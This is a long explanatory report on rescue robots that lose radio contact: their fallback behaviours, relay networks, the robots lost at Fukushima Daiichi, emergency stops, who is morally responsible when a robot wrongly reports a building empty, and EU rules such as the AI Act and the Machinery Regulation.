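Stopping is a natural default for ground robots because a stationary robot rarely hits anyone, but it can block a stairway. The Survey Runner, one of the robots at Fukushima Daiichi, weighed 45 kilograms and could climb stairs as narrow as 70 centimetres, according to *運用実績の収集・アーカイブ化*, the Japanese industry ministry's archive of robots used there. A robot that stops on stairs that narrow leaves hardly any room for a firefighter carrying someone down.

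A drone that loses contact cannot hover indefinitely, because hovering drains its battery, but it can land to save power. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes a system in which a landed drone could also relay signals for other robots.

A robot returning through a building has to retrace its route, because a straight line would lead through walls. Outdoors, a drone can fly home at a height the pilot chose before take-off, as the Boulder squad's drones did. But the pilot can only choose that height based on the aircraft they know about at the time. If a rescue helicopter arrives after the drone loses contact, nobody can tell the drone to stay out of its way.

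Going back only as far as the last good signal is quicker, and it returns control to the operator. But radio gets through openings such as doorways and stairwells, where a stopped robot may block people. The signal there may also have weakened since the robot passed. According to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the robots of Team CoSTAR, another entrant in DARPA's contest, stopped exploring after a period out of contact and moved towards a strong signal. If their stored data was not being sent after 60 seconds, they tried a place nearer the base.

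Kleiner writes in *Why The Future Of Disaster Relief Will Rely On Robots* that the teams that did best in the contest let robots explore alone for a set time and then return to radio range to report. That works well for mapping but can delay urgent news. Suppose a robot has 30 minutes and finds a casualty after six, at a point six minutes' drive from radio range. If it turns back at once, the news arrives after 12 minutes. If it uses its full time, the news arrives after 30, and someone who is bleeding heavily may have died. Turning back at once leaves the other rooms unsearched, unless a second robot is nearby. In *NeBula* (2021), a robot could hand its data to a "data mule", another robot that was already returning.

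Behaviours that involve moving work only if the robot can still move. CoSTAR's software detected stuck robots by comparing their commanded and measured speeds. If a Spot fell, it tried a preset movement to sit up again. Such measures have limits, and Kleiner reports that after an hour of DARPA's contest, most teams had only one or two working robots left.

A service can combine the behaviours. For example, a robot could pause for 30 seconds, go back to where it last had a good signal, and then continue to the entrance. Crews inside the building need to know the sequence so they can keep out of the robot's way.

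### Cables, relays and mesh networks

A robot with a better link needs its fallback behaviour less often. The simplest option is a tether, a cable that carries commands and video however thick the walls are. But a tether limits how far the robot can go, catches on corners and can trip people. Tranzatto and colleagues describe how the CERBERUS team gave one wheeled robot an optical fibre and had walking robots drop small radio relays on the operator's command.

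Each relay in *CERBERUS* had enough battery for about two hours. That was plenty for a 60-minute contest, but a search of a collapsed building can last for days, and someone or something would have to replace the relays. Software also has difficulty choosing where to drop a relay because the signal is so unpredictable.

In a mesh network, each radio relays messages for the others, so messages can take another route if one radio fails. A mesh can't cover a whole cave, so *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) accepted gaps and used a "backbone" of relays from the entrance, which robots could leave and rejoin. It chose network software that reconnects quickly over software that finds the best route, because a robot may be in range only briefly. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) adds that when the link is intermittent, the order in which robots send data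 matters. In a rescue, a picture of a possible casualty should go before a map.

Robots can serve as relays, but a robot parked as a relay is not searching, and if it breaks down, it may cut off every robot beyond it.

The Australian CSIRO team began with a fixed chain of relays. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) explains that the team then switched to giving its robots enough autonomy to work out of range and come back. When it later reviewed one round of the contest, it found that the robots had dropped only a few relays. Most data had travelled through the radios on the robots or arrived when they returned. The team therefore depended heavily on what its robots did out of contact, even though it had more relays available.

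In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security described an assessment in El Paso, Texas, in which US responders tried mesh radios and a four-legged robot. The robot, RADēCO's Cerberus, is a Spot with cameras, an arm and communications equipment, and is unrelated to the contest team. Responders move it remotely, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), so it depends on a link in the places where the department expects radio to be unreliable. The announcement gives no test results. A buyer would want to know how far into a building the signal reached and what the robot did when the signal failed.

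### The robots lost at Fukushima

More than one kind of robot has become stranded at the Fukushima Daiichi plant since the accident of March 2011. The table lists five well-documented cases, only two of which began with a loss of contact.

| Robot | Date and place | What failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Hawk drone | June 2011, above Unit 2 | Engine | Came down on the reactor building's roof while taking an air sample |
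| Quince 1 | October 2011, inside Unit 2 | Communication cable | Stranded on the third floor after surveying the fifth |
| Survey Runner | July 2012, basement of Unit 3 | Cable link | Left behind with its sound recorder, after most of its other work |
| Shape-changing robot | April 2015, Unit 1 containment vessel | Movement | Stuck after 14 of 18 measuring points |
| Scorpion | February 2017, Unit 2 containment vessel | Drive belt | Abandoned after sending back radiation readings |

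Quince trailed hundreds of metres of cable, which made it harder to move. As it came back down from the fifth floor, the cable snagged and broke, leaving the robot unable to return. Kon reports in *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed* that the radiation was too high for workers to fetch it. The Star's *Japan's long war to shut down Fukushima* (2013) put the robot's cost at US$6 million. The mission was a partial success, since Asama (2021), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima*, counts the fifth-floor survey as completed. Software that let Quince return on its own might have saved it, but the robot would have had to go down stairs unsupervised with a broken cable behind it.

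Its successors, Quince 2 and Quince 3, had a radio and a device that wound the cable in automatically. If one robot's cable broke, a second could drive close enough to restore communication by radio, and both could leave. Quince 2 reached Unit 2's fifth floor in February 2012.

That November, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), planned to inspect a duct with three robots. FRIGO-MA would work by cable, a PackBot would light the scene, and Quince 2 would stand by in case the cable broke. METI records that FRIGO-MA's cable reel failed and that the other two robots did the inspection without it. The backup worked, but it required an extra robot.

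The two robots in the containment vessels, the steel structures around the reactors, had a different problem. According to TEPCO, fallen objects blocked the planned route of the robot in Unit 1, and it got stuck on another route. TEPCO then cut its cable and left it there. A better communications link would not have freed it. In Unit 2, Scorpion's left belt failed, but BloombergNEF reports that such robots were expected to end up inside a reactor anyway. It was reasonable to lose a machine to learn the dose rate where Scorpion stopped. World Nuclear News' *Survey under way of Fukushima Daiichi 1 vessel* gives that rate as about 210 sieverts an hour, enough to give a person a lethal dose within minutes.

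Later advice from Japanese engineers focuses on getting robots out and keeping them partly working. Arai (2019), in *Robots Technology for Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Stations*, recommends that any robot entering a containment vessel be sized so that it can be rescued. Asama (2024), in *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi*, blames the losses directly on communication failures, operating errors and radiation damage. Among other measures, he recommends combining cable with radio and designing robots to lose abilities gradually. In one test, software combined images from four cameras into a view of the robot from above. Gamma radiation disabled the cameras one at a time, after 23, 54, 82 and 94 minutes, and the software kept rebuilding the view from those that still worked.

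Operators now work on the melted fuel with long, very slow devices that they push in from outside and can pull back out. In 2024, an extendable device called Telesco needed a week to get into position and another to come out, and TEPCO halted it when images from two of its four cameras failed, according to ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*. By October 2026, the company had removed about 0.9 grams of an estimated 880 tons. On 2 October, it began inserting a robotic arm into Unit 2, where the arm will cut away obstructing rails and cables with water jets and collect images for about half a year. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that TEPCO expects to start removing debris in 2027, probably several grams.

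Halting is a good fallback for the work at Fukushima because nobody is trapped and a delay of weeks is tolerable, but rescuers seldom have that much time. The case for halting at Fukushima may also change, because Japan's government and TEPCO plan to use AI-controlled robots to conduct surveys, cut pipes and retrieve debris (Kim, 2026, *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*). Large-scale retrieval is not due to begin until fiscal 2037.

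### Who can reach the emergency stop?

An emergency stop halts a robot whatever its software is doing, but a stop sent by radio doesn't work when the link is lost. Neither do the human takeovers that DARPA's Triage Challenge required. Designers can instead make the robot move only while it receives a steady signal. This protects people nearby, but the robot then halts whenever the signal drops and cannot return by itself.

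A button on the robot works without radio, but only for someone who can reach it. UBTECH tells users of one of its robots to press a button on the remote controller first and, if that does not work in time, to press another on the robot's back. A casualty pinned in front of the robot could not reach either button.

Satyress Robotics, a Californian start-up, has published unusual ways for bystanders to disable its planned rescue robot, Threehalves. The four-legged machine is nearly seven feet tall, weighs about 240 pounds (109 kilograms) and is meant to carry tools such as chainsaws while an operator within sight steers it. The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top* describes a stop button on its stomach and air tanks in its chest and on its back. If the tanks lose pressure, pins lock every joint, so a bystander could stop the robot by piercing a tank with a knife or a bullet. The company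 reasons that nobody can guarantee software will never fail. A raised palm also stops the robot, according to Electronics For You.

The locking pins work on the same sound principle as lorry brakes, which engage when pressure is lost. The other methods are less suited to a disaster. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026) points out that shooting a robot may be illegal, and a bullet fired into smoke could hit a casualty. A person waving for help might stop the robot by accident. The robot is also very heavy and could block a doorway once its joints lock, so rescuers would need a way to release them and drag it aside. Threehalves does not work yet, and Satyress expects any sale to be more than two years away.

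### Permission given in advance

A person can also make the decision before the link fails, by approving an area, a time limit and a list of permitted actions. Suppose a commander sends a robot into one wing of a damaged hospital and expects to lose contact at the second fire door. She allows it to search the ground floor for 20 minutes, make a map, talk to anyone it finds and drop relays. If it finds a casualty, it must leave a relay beside them and come back at once. Everything else is forbidden, including opening closed doors, moving debris and marking a room as empty.

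Such a list is more precise than an order to finish the task, and it lets a human commander decide in advance everything she can describe beforehand. She can foresee which kinds of act might hurt someone, where crews will be working and how urgent a report of a casualty would be. A fire service can write and test most of the list before any emergency.

The operator cannot foresee what will change after the robot goes out of range. If a crew has to enter the wing 12 minutes later, she can withdraw the robot's permission only if a slow backup radio still gets through. Otherwise the crew has to assume that the robot could be moving anywhere in its area. A shorter time limit reduces this risk, but it also reduces how far the robot can go. With a 20-minute limit, the robot has to turn round after ten minutes if the trip back takes as long as the trip out.

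The limits also depend on the robot's own measurements. A robot that misjudges its position can leave the permitted area without detecting the error, and after a collapse there may be no clear boundary between the ground floor and the one above.

The list of acts is the hardest part to get right. Suppose the robot finds a man struggling to breathe with a loose ceiling tile across his face. Because it is banned from moving debris, it has to leave the tile there. If the commander had allowed it to remove light objects, it could help him, but it might also pull away a tile that was holding back rubble above someone else. She has to decide which mistake would be worse before she knows which situation the robot will find, and her best guide is how reliably it has told the two apart in tests.

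## Who is responsible when a rescue robot errs?

A commander who decides in advance what a robot may do can be held responsible for a death she did not foresee. In a hypothetical case, a gas explosion damages an office building. A robot searches every floor and reports the building empty. Its operator confirms the report, and the incident commander sends her only crew to the building next door. But a cleaner is lying in a storeroom in the office building, under a ceiling panel and a layer of dust. He dies four hours later, and doctors conclude that he would have lived if the crew had searched there.

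According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), accounts of moral responsibility usually hold a person responsible only if they caused or contributed to the harm and understood enough about the situation. After a rescue robot errs, an inquiry can therefore ask what each person could know and control.

### Six candidates for blame

Suppose a developer found that its software detects 90% of people in full view but only 50% of people partly covered by debris. The manufacturer printed the 90% figure in the manual, with a warning that covered people are harder to detect. The certifier tested only people in full view. The fire service then wrote a procedure that lets a commander move a crew once the operator has confirmed that a building is empty. The operator was also watching two other robots, and her screen showed a floor plan on which searched rooms turned green, but no pictures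 of the rooms.

| Candidate | What they could know | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | That robots sometimes miss people, but not what this one had seen | Whether to press "confirm" |
| Incident commander | The 90% figure, and that ceilings had come down | Where the crew went |
| Fire service | That explosions bury people | The purchase, the training, the number of robots per operator and the procedure |
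| Manufacturer | Both detection figures | The manual, the screen and the sale |
| Software developer | Both detection figures, but not how the service would use the reports | The detector and the wording of its reports |
| Certifier | That its test left out covered people | The test and the wording of the certificate |

The missing figure could have changed the commander's decision. If one in five such buildings has a person inside, 100 buildings will hold 20 people. A robot that finds 90% of them will miss two and report 82 buildings empty, so one in 41 of those reports will be wrong. A robot that finds only 50% will miss ten, and one in nine of its reports of an empty building will be wrong. The commander might reasonably move her crew if one report in 41 is wrong, but order a second look if one in nine is.

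The operator is the least to blame. She could have refused to confirm the report, but nothing on her screen gave her a reason to. The commander decided to move the crew away, though she relied on a figure that did not apply to a building full of fallen ceilings. She knew about the ceilings, so it is fair to criticise her for not asking whether the figure still applied.

More of the blame belongs to the fire service and the manufacturer. The service's procedure allowed crews to leave when the robot detected nobody, and the manufacturer left the 50% figure out of the manual. The developer's share depends partly on whether she reported the result to her managers. She could also have made the software report "nobody detected" instead of "empty". The certifier is more to blame if it approved the robot for collapsed buildings than if its certificate clearly covered only people in full view.

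Some people have proposed holding the robot itself responsible too. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" with obligations of their own. Critics replied that the difficulty of holding such persons accountable would outweigh any moral benefit, as *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) recounts. A robot cannot regret the cleaner's death, and blaming it would mostly help the people who built and used it.

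### The argument for a responsibility gap

In the cases so far, somebody had the knowledge that others lacked. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody had it. Suppose the robot keeps learning during a mission. After the operator rejects 40 false alarms caused by dusty coats, the software learns to ignore dusty shapes, including the cleaner. Nobody told it to do this or knew that it had.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can justly be blamed for some harms of this kind. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

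1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so its manufacturer and operator cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. Therefore, neither is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias illustrates this with a vehicle on Mars. If a technician on Earth steers it into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. If the vehicle has taught itself which ground is safe and drives into the hole, the operator gave no bad command, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap.

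Another of his examples, closer to rescue, is software that diagnoses lung cancer and could serve rural areas with no senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would restore responsibility, but the software is needed because no expert is there. A robot that searches beyond radio range has the same problem.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. His reasoning runs as follows:

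1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its designers and commanders are responsible for what it does.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore, it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

An army could declare the commanding officer responsible. Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes bear full responsibility for actions they had no control over (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

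Sparrow's second premise hardly fits the robot in the office building. He means machines that act on something like their own desires, beliefs and values, and he says that weapons that merely steer themselves to a target raise no new ethical questions. A robot that drives through rooms and compares shapes with a threshold is much more like those weapons. Matthias's argument requires only unpredictable learning, so it applies to the robot that learned to ignore dust. A service can avoid that version of the problem by preventing the software from changing during a mission. The developer still could not predict which person the robot would miss, but she could measure how often it misses people.

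### Is there really a gap?

Many philosophers doubt that autonomous machines create a new responsibility gap. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a patient dies after an AI triage tool wrongly gives them low priority, and cites recent work suggesting that such cases may be easier to resolve than they look. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that one would not necessarily be a problem.

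The sceptics' best argument is that people are responsible for the earlier decision to rely on the machine. The developer could foresee that software which learns from rejections might learn the wrong lesson, even if nobody could foresee that the robot would ignore dusty shapes. She let it learn anyway, the manufacturer sold it, and the fire service used it where lives were at stake. A driver who sets off with worn brakes doesn't know whom she will hit, but people rightly blame her for the crash. Schieman, who disputes Sparrow's conclusion, likewise accepts that people who release lethal robots are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots then do.

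Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a separate issue. For a rescue service it is the main issue, because people can examine and change the decision to trust the machine.

He has a stronger reply when everyone has been careful. Suppose the developer tested the learning method thoroughly, the manufacturer disclosed every result, and the service had good evidence that the robot would find more people than its crews could, but the cleaner still dies. There may be nobody to blame, but human searches also miss people despite reasonable care. It would be new for a service to rely on this excuse routinely without checking whether its robots kept making the same mistake.

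Responsibility can also be divided among people before a mission. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command. Fire services have one too, so the operator could answer for how she watched the robots, the commander for moving the crew, and the chief for the procedure. Assigning responsibility in advance changes how people behave, because a commander who knows she will answer for declaring a building empty has a reason to ask about covered victims.

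But the manufacturer and certifier are outside that chain, and a fire chief cannot order a company to hand over its test results. Matthias has come to stress corporate power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### When the operator takes the blame

If several organisations share responsibility, each has a motive to pass it on, and the person nearest the machine is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect its occupants, a nominal supervisor can absorb the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

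In the office case, the operator's name is in the record next to the word "confirmed". An inquiry that stopped there could call the death human error and recommend retraining her. But she had no pictures to check and two other robots to watch, and people miss such errors even when they supervise only one robot. Albrecht and colleagues would say that pressing the button did not make her meaningfully responsible. People might blame her anyway, as most of the ambulance staff in the Himeji survey blamed the crew of a self-driving ambulance.

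Supervisors seem to feel less responsible when they have no real choice. Faas and colleagues had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times, for example because of bad weather. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Some could choose from six actions. For others, software greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

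People with only one action felt significantly less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. There was no significant difference between people with two, four and six actions, so a choice between two actions was enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were, and its online crashes hurt nobody. The result still poses a problem for designers, because people with only one available action also made the best decisions. Limiting their actions made the drone safer but removed much of the reason for having a person there. Faas and colleagues warn designers against solving this with pseudo-choices that don't let the supervisor change the outcome.

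The operator in the office building had something close to a pseudo-choice. If she had been able to see the storeroom and send the robot back, refusing to confirm the report would have been a real alternative. If she had then confirmed it without looking at a picture of the cleaner's hand, she would have met both conditions for blame and could not have called herself a scapegoat.

### Tracking and tracing

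In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an account of meaningful human control meant to prevent these problems through design. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) summarises its two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one designer or user who properly understands it both technically and morally.

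The robot in the office building fails the tracking condition because it marked the storeroom green once its camera had passed over it. Someone could have been lying under the fallen ceiling, which was a strong reason to look again. A robot that tracked this reason would have marked the room as unresolved.

It arguably also fails the tracing condition. The developer understood the detector but didn't know that a fire service would move a crew based on its reports. The commander understood what moving the crew could mean for someone inside but didn't know how often the detector missed covered people. The necessary understanding existed, but no one person had all of it. The service could have fixed this before the mission by getting the 50% figure from the manufacturer and teaching it to commanders.

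Critics doubt that tracking can help identify who is responsible. Verhagen and colleagues report the objection that moral reasons of this kind are facts, and facts are the same for everyone. The chance that debris was hiding someone was a reason for the operator, the commander and the developer alike, so it cannot show which of them was responsible. On this view, tracing alone should determine who is responsible, while tracking remains useful as a standard for the robot's design.

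Verhagen and colleagues also asked five experts on meaningful human control about several difficult cases. The experts agreed that a bad outcome doesn't prove that control was missing, since a person in control can make a mistake. All five thought control was lacking when an overloaded operator failed to step in. One called this "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility", a description that fits the operator in the office case well.

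### Experiments on control in rescue

A robot can follow a person's moral priorities without that person feeling in control of it. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) asked 34 people to lead a simulated urban rescue. They first ranked characteristics such as a victim's age, vital signs and difficulty of rescue, and the robot used their ranking to choose whom to save first. For half the participants, the robot also explained its next choice and how a different ranking would have changed it.

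The explanations raised the average situation awareness score from 30 to 41 out of 100, but did not change how much control participants felt, which averaged about 3.1 out of 5 in both groups. Participants could only watch once the rescue had started, and one complained, "I could not override its choice of victim." Others felt in control because the robot acted on their ranking. The study was small and most participants were under 25, but it suggests that explanations do little to make supervisors feel in control when they cannot act on them.

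*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 72 people worked with two simulated firefighting robots on tasks based on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its own robot. Each robot estimated how morally sensitive a decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and passed it to the person if the estimate was above a threshold, which was 3.5 for one robot and 5 for the other. People could also take decisions back from the robot at any time.

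For the decision to send firefighters in to rescue someone, the estimate rose as the building came closer to collapse. If the building was dangerously hot and the victim was far from the fire, the estimate was 6.47 minus 0.05 for each minute the building could still stand. With 40 minutes left, it was 4.47, so the first robot would ask the person and the second would decide for itself. With 20 minutes left, it was 5.47, and both would ask.

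The researchers scored control on five measures, including how well people understood the robot and how responsible they felt. The overall score was the lowest of the five, so someone with excellent controls but a poor understanding of the robot would still score badly. People had significantly more control over the robot that asked more often. Poor understanding was the most common reason for a low score.

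Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one left 71% of decisions to people and the other 19%. This weakens the case for holding supervisors responsible, because people can't answer for decisions they don't know the robot is making. Participants took back more decisions when the robot described the possible consequences, so how it presents a decision can help. But none of the decisions was about declaring a building empty, and the simulated robots could detect any victim in a neighbouring square of the map. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a supervisor's control over a robot that has missed someone.

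### Does it matter that the robot came to help?

Sparrow's argument rests on the respect that armies owe the people they kill. If nobody accepts responsibility for an enemy's death, he writes, the army has treated that person like vermin. In a rescue, nobody decides to kill anyone, and if a robot misses a victim whom only a robot could have reached, that victim is no worse off than if no robot had been sent.

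The robot's report left the cleaner worse off because it sent a crew away, so the fire service owes his family more of an explanation than it would if it had been unable to search the building. Sparrow also says grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. It would be strange if an enemy soldier's relatives had this right and the cleaner's relatives didn't.

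Sparrow accepts that some deaths, even in war, are accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to identify anyone responsible. By that standard, one unexplained death would not rule out rescue robots, but a service should not use a robot whose errors nobody could ever trace to a responsible person.

Rescue also differs from war in who takes the risk. Anyone in a city might need its rescue robots, so residents could reasonably accept a machine that occasionally fails if it improves everyone's chances of survival. An enemy soldier has no such reason to accept an autonomous weapon. The argument is weaker if the benefits are unequal, for example if the robot finds young people more reliably than old ones.

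*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017), written to inform purchases of security equipment, draws a similar distinction. It applies one set of criteria to all robots, including rescue robots, and a second set only to those designed to harm people or destroy objects. Rescue robots therefore have fewer criteria to meet, but the first set still takes account of malfunctions and unexpected circumstances, which Christen and colleagues consider more likely to have severe consequences in a rescue than in a factory.

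### What the family needs

The cleaner's family can get an answer only if someone kept the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that after a failure people expect an account of what happened, and that more complex systems make this harder to give. A useful log would record which parts of the storeroom the camera covered, the detector's confidence score, what the operator's screen displayed and what the commander received. It would also preserve the exact version of the software, which is essential if the robot learns during missions. Investigators could then tell whether the operator ignored a picture or never received it.

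The log could include the robot's explanations. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a firefighting system that proposes and explains each intermediate destination as the robot drives towards it. Investigators should compare such explanations with the sensor data, because a plausible explanation can still be wrong.

Robots' logs also record the rescuers, and Battistuzzi and colleagues describe a concern that these recordings will expose crews to a new kind of scrutiny. Many legal systems protect rescuers who act reasonably and in good faith, but a recording can still damage a career. If managers use logs to punish small mistakes, crews may stop using the robots. A service could use the logs only for investigations and training, except in cases of serious misconduct.

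Before the mission, the rescue service must name the person who will decide whether a building is empty. Without the evidence, time and authority to overrule the robot, that person would only be a scapegoat. If the robot will be out of contact, the service should also name the person who approves what it may do during that time. An inquiry should still be free to examine the manufacturer's role.

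The fire service and the manufacturer each have a stake in the investigation's outcome, so neither should run it. In the office case, the most important fact was an unpublished test result. An independent investigator would need the power to demand that result and to question the certifier about what its test left out. The investigator should also examine near misses and successful searches, since a single death cannot show whether the robot often misses covered people.

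Victims' families should not have to wait for the end of an investigation to be compensated. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Fire services and manufacturers could pay into a fund that compensates families without requiring them to prove who was to blame. Contributions should rise with a robot's record of serious errors, or manufacturers would have less reason to fix them. The family would still be owed an explanation, but the investigator could take a year to find it without leaving them in financial trouble. Witnesses would also have less reason to hide their mistakes.

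## What the law requires before and after a failure

Before a rescue robot enters service, the law mainly regulates machines that could hit someone and software that ranks people in need. It does much less to regulate a robot that could wrongly report a building empty. If someone dies because of such a report, a European family will soon have a fairly good claim against the manufacturer. An American family may have one too, but is more likely to find that the fire service is immune.

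### Which rescue software is high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(d) covers software that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, decides where they go first, or triages emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a commander's display that combines data from responders, sensors and "autonomous rescue robots or drones" to show casualties' locations and body temperatures. The Commission treats the display as exempt because it presents facts without using them to prioritise anyone. But it classes software that recommends where to send firefighters in a wildfire as high-risk, even though staff make the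 decision. A manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person approve the output.

| What the software does | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Steers the robot through rubble | Outside Annex III, but machinery rules apply |
| Shows the commander where casualties are | Exempt, if it does not rank them |
| Ranks casualties for treatment | High-risk |
| Recommends which building a crew should go to | High-risk |
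| Reports that a building is empty | Unclear |

A commander may move a crew because a robot reports "empty", though a manufacturer could argue that the report is a plain fact, like a casualty's position. The Commission would treat linked software as one system if the joint output materially influences an individual decision. The report is more likely to fall under the high-risk rules if the robot sends it straight to dispatch software than if an operator reads it out over the radio, even though the danger to someone inside is the same. Manufacturers also make the first assessment themselves, which gives them a reason to describe the report as mere information.

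The Commission's guidelines will not settle the question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

The Act, as reproduced by ETO, a US technology-policy project, excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion would cover an army's own triage robot but not the same model bought by a fire service.

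### What the overseer must be able to do

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires manufacturers to supply high-risk systems in a form that people can oversee. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that overseers must be able to override the system's decisions and interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

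Article 14 does not require a person to approve each of a robot's actions. A robot could rank casualties and comply, provided that a human supervisor could understand, overrule and stop it. The supervisor might still not catch an error in time.

The fire service must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a high-risk system may have caused a death, the manufacturer must notify the authorities within ten days of learning about the death. In the case of the cleaner in the office building, both the manufacturer and the fire service would struggle to defend the operator's working conditions, but only if the robot counted as high-risk.

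The Act relaxes its rules in emergencies. Under the European Commission's *Recital 130*, civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk system without prior authorisation if they request authorisation while using it or afterwards. Article 46, which Springlex reproduces, allows this when there is an imminent threat to someone's life, among other situations. If the regulator refuses, the authorities must stop using the system and discard its results. This requirement is a poor fit for rescues, because nobody can undo a search and a victim's family may need the results as evidence.

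### Rules for robots as machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers firefighters' ground robots but excludes machines built specially for the military or police. Drones come under aviation law.

The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines, which travel and work without an operator's constant involvement, to either stay inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby. Nobody can fence off the inside of a collapsed building, so a rescue robot working there has to detect people under dust and debris, both to save them and to avoid driving over them.

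Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function. This gives a remote supervisor an accurate view of the machine's movements, warns her of danger and lets her stop the machine, restart it or move it to safety. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. A strict reading would prevent a robot from searching beyond radio range, but the Regulation defines the supervision as "non-permanent", which may allow gaps in contact. The rule for remote-controlled machines is clearer, since they must stop if no valid signal arrives within a set time.

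Manufacturers must also ensure that software performing a safety function stores data about its safety decisions for a year, and that a log of software versions is kept for five years. These records are for authorities that check whether the machine complies, so a family cannot demand them under the Regulation.

The AI Act would originally have applied to high-risk AI in machinery alongside these rules. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into a part of the Act where few provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, notes that the existing safety requirements still apply in full until then. A robot's triage software would still fall under Annex III of the AI Act, so the robot's driving and its ranking of casualties could come under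 different laws.

Manufacturers may also be able to sell machines sooner in a crisis. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, describes amendments that let them sell "crisis-relevant" machines without the usual CE mark of conformity.

All these machinery rules protect people from the robot itself. They do little for someone the robot fails to find.

### When the European duties begin

| Date | What changes |
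|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for new national laws on product liability |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including dispatch and triage |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices; AI requirements for machinery must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

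Triage software that sorts patients without a clinical assessment would have to comply by December 2027. If the software assesses patients clinically, it may be a medical device, and the deadline could then be August 2028.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, and lists the rest as still in development.

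Older designs have more time to comply. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a triage system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A fire service could therefore buy a new robot in 2029 with software that does not have to comply until August 2030. Systems not meant for public authorities, such as one for a private ambulance company, have no deadline unless the manufacturer significantly changes the design.

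### Drones beyond the pilot's sight in the United States

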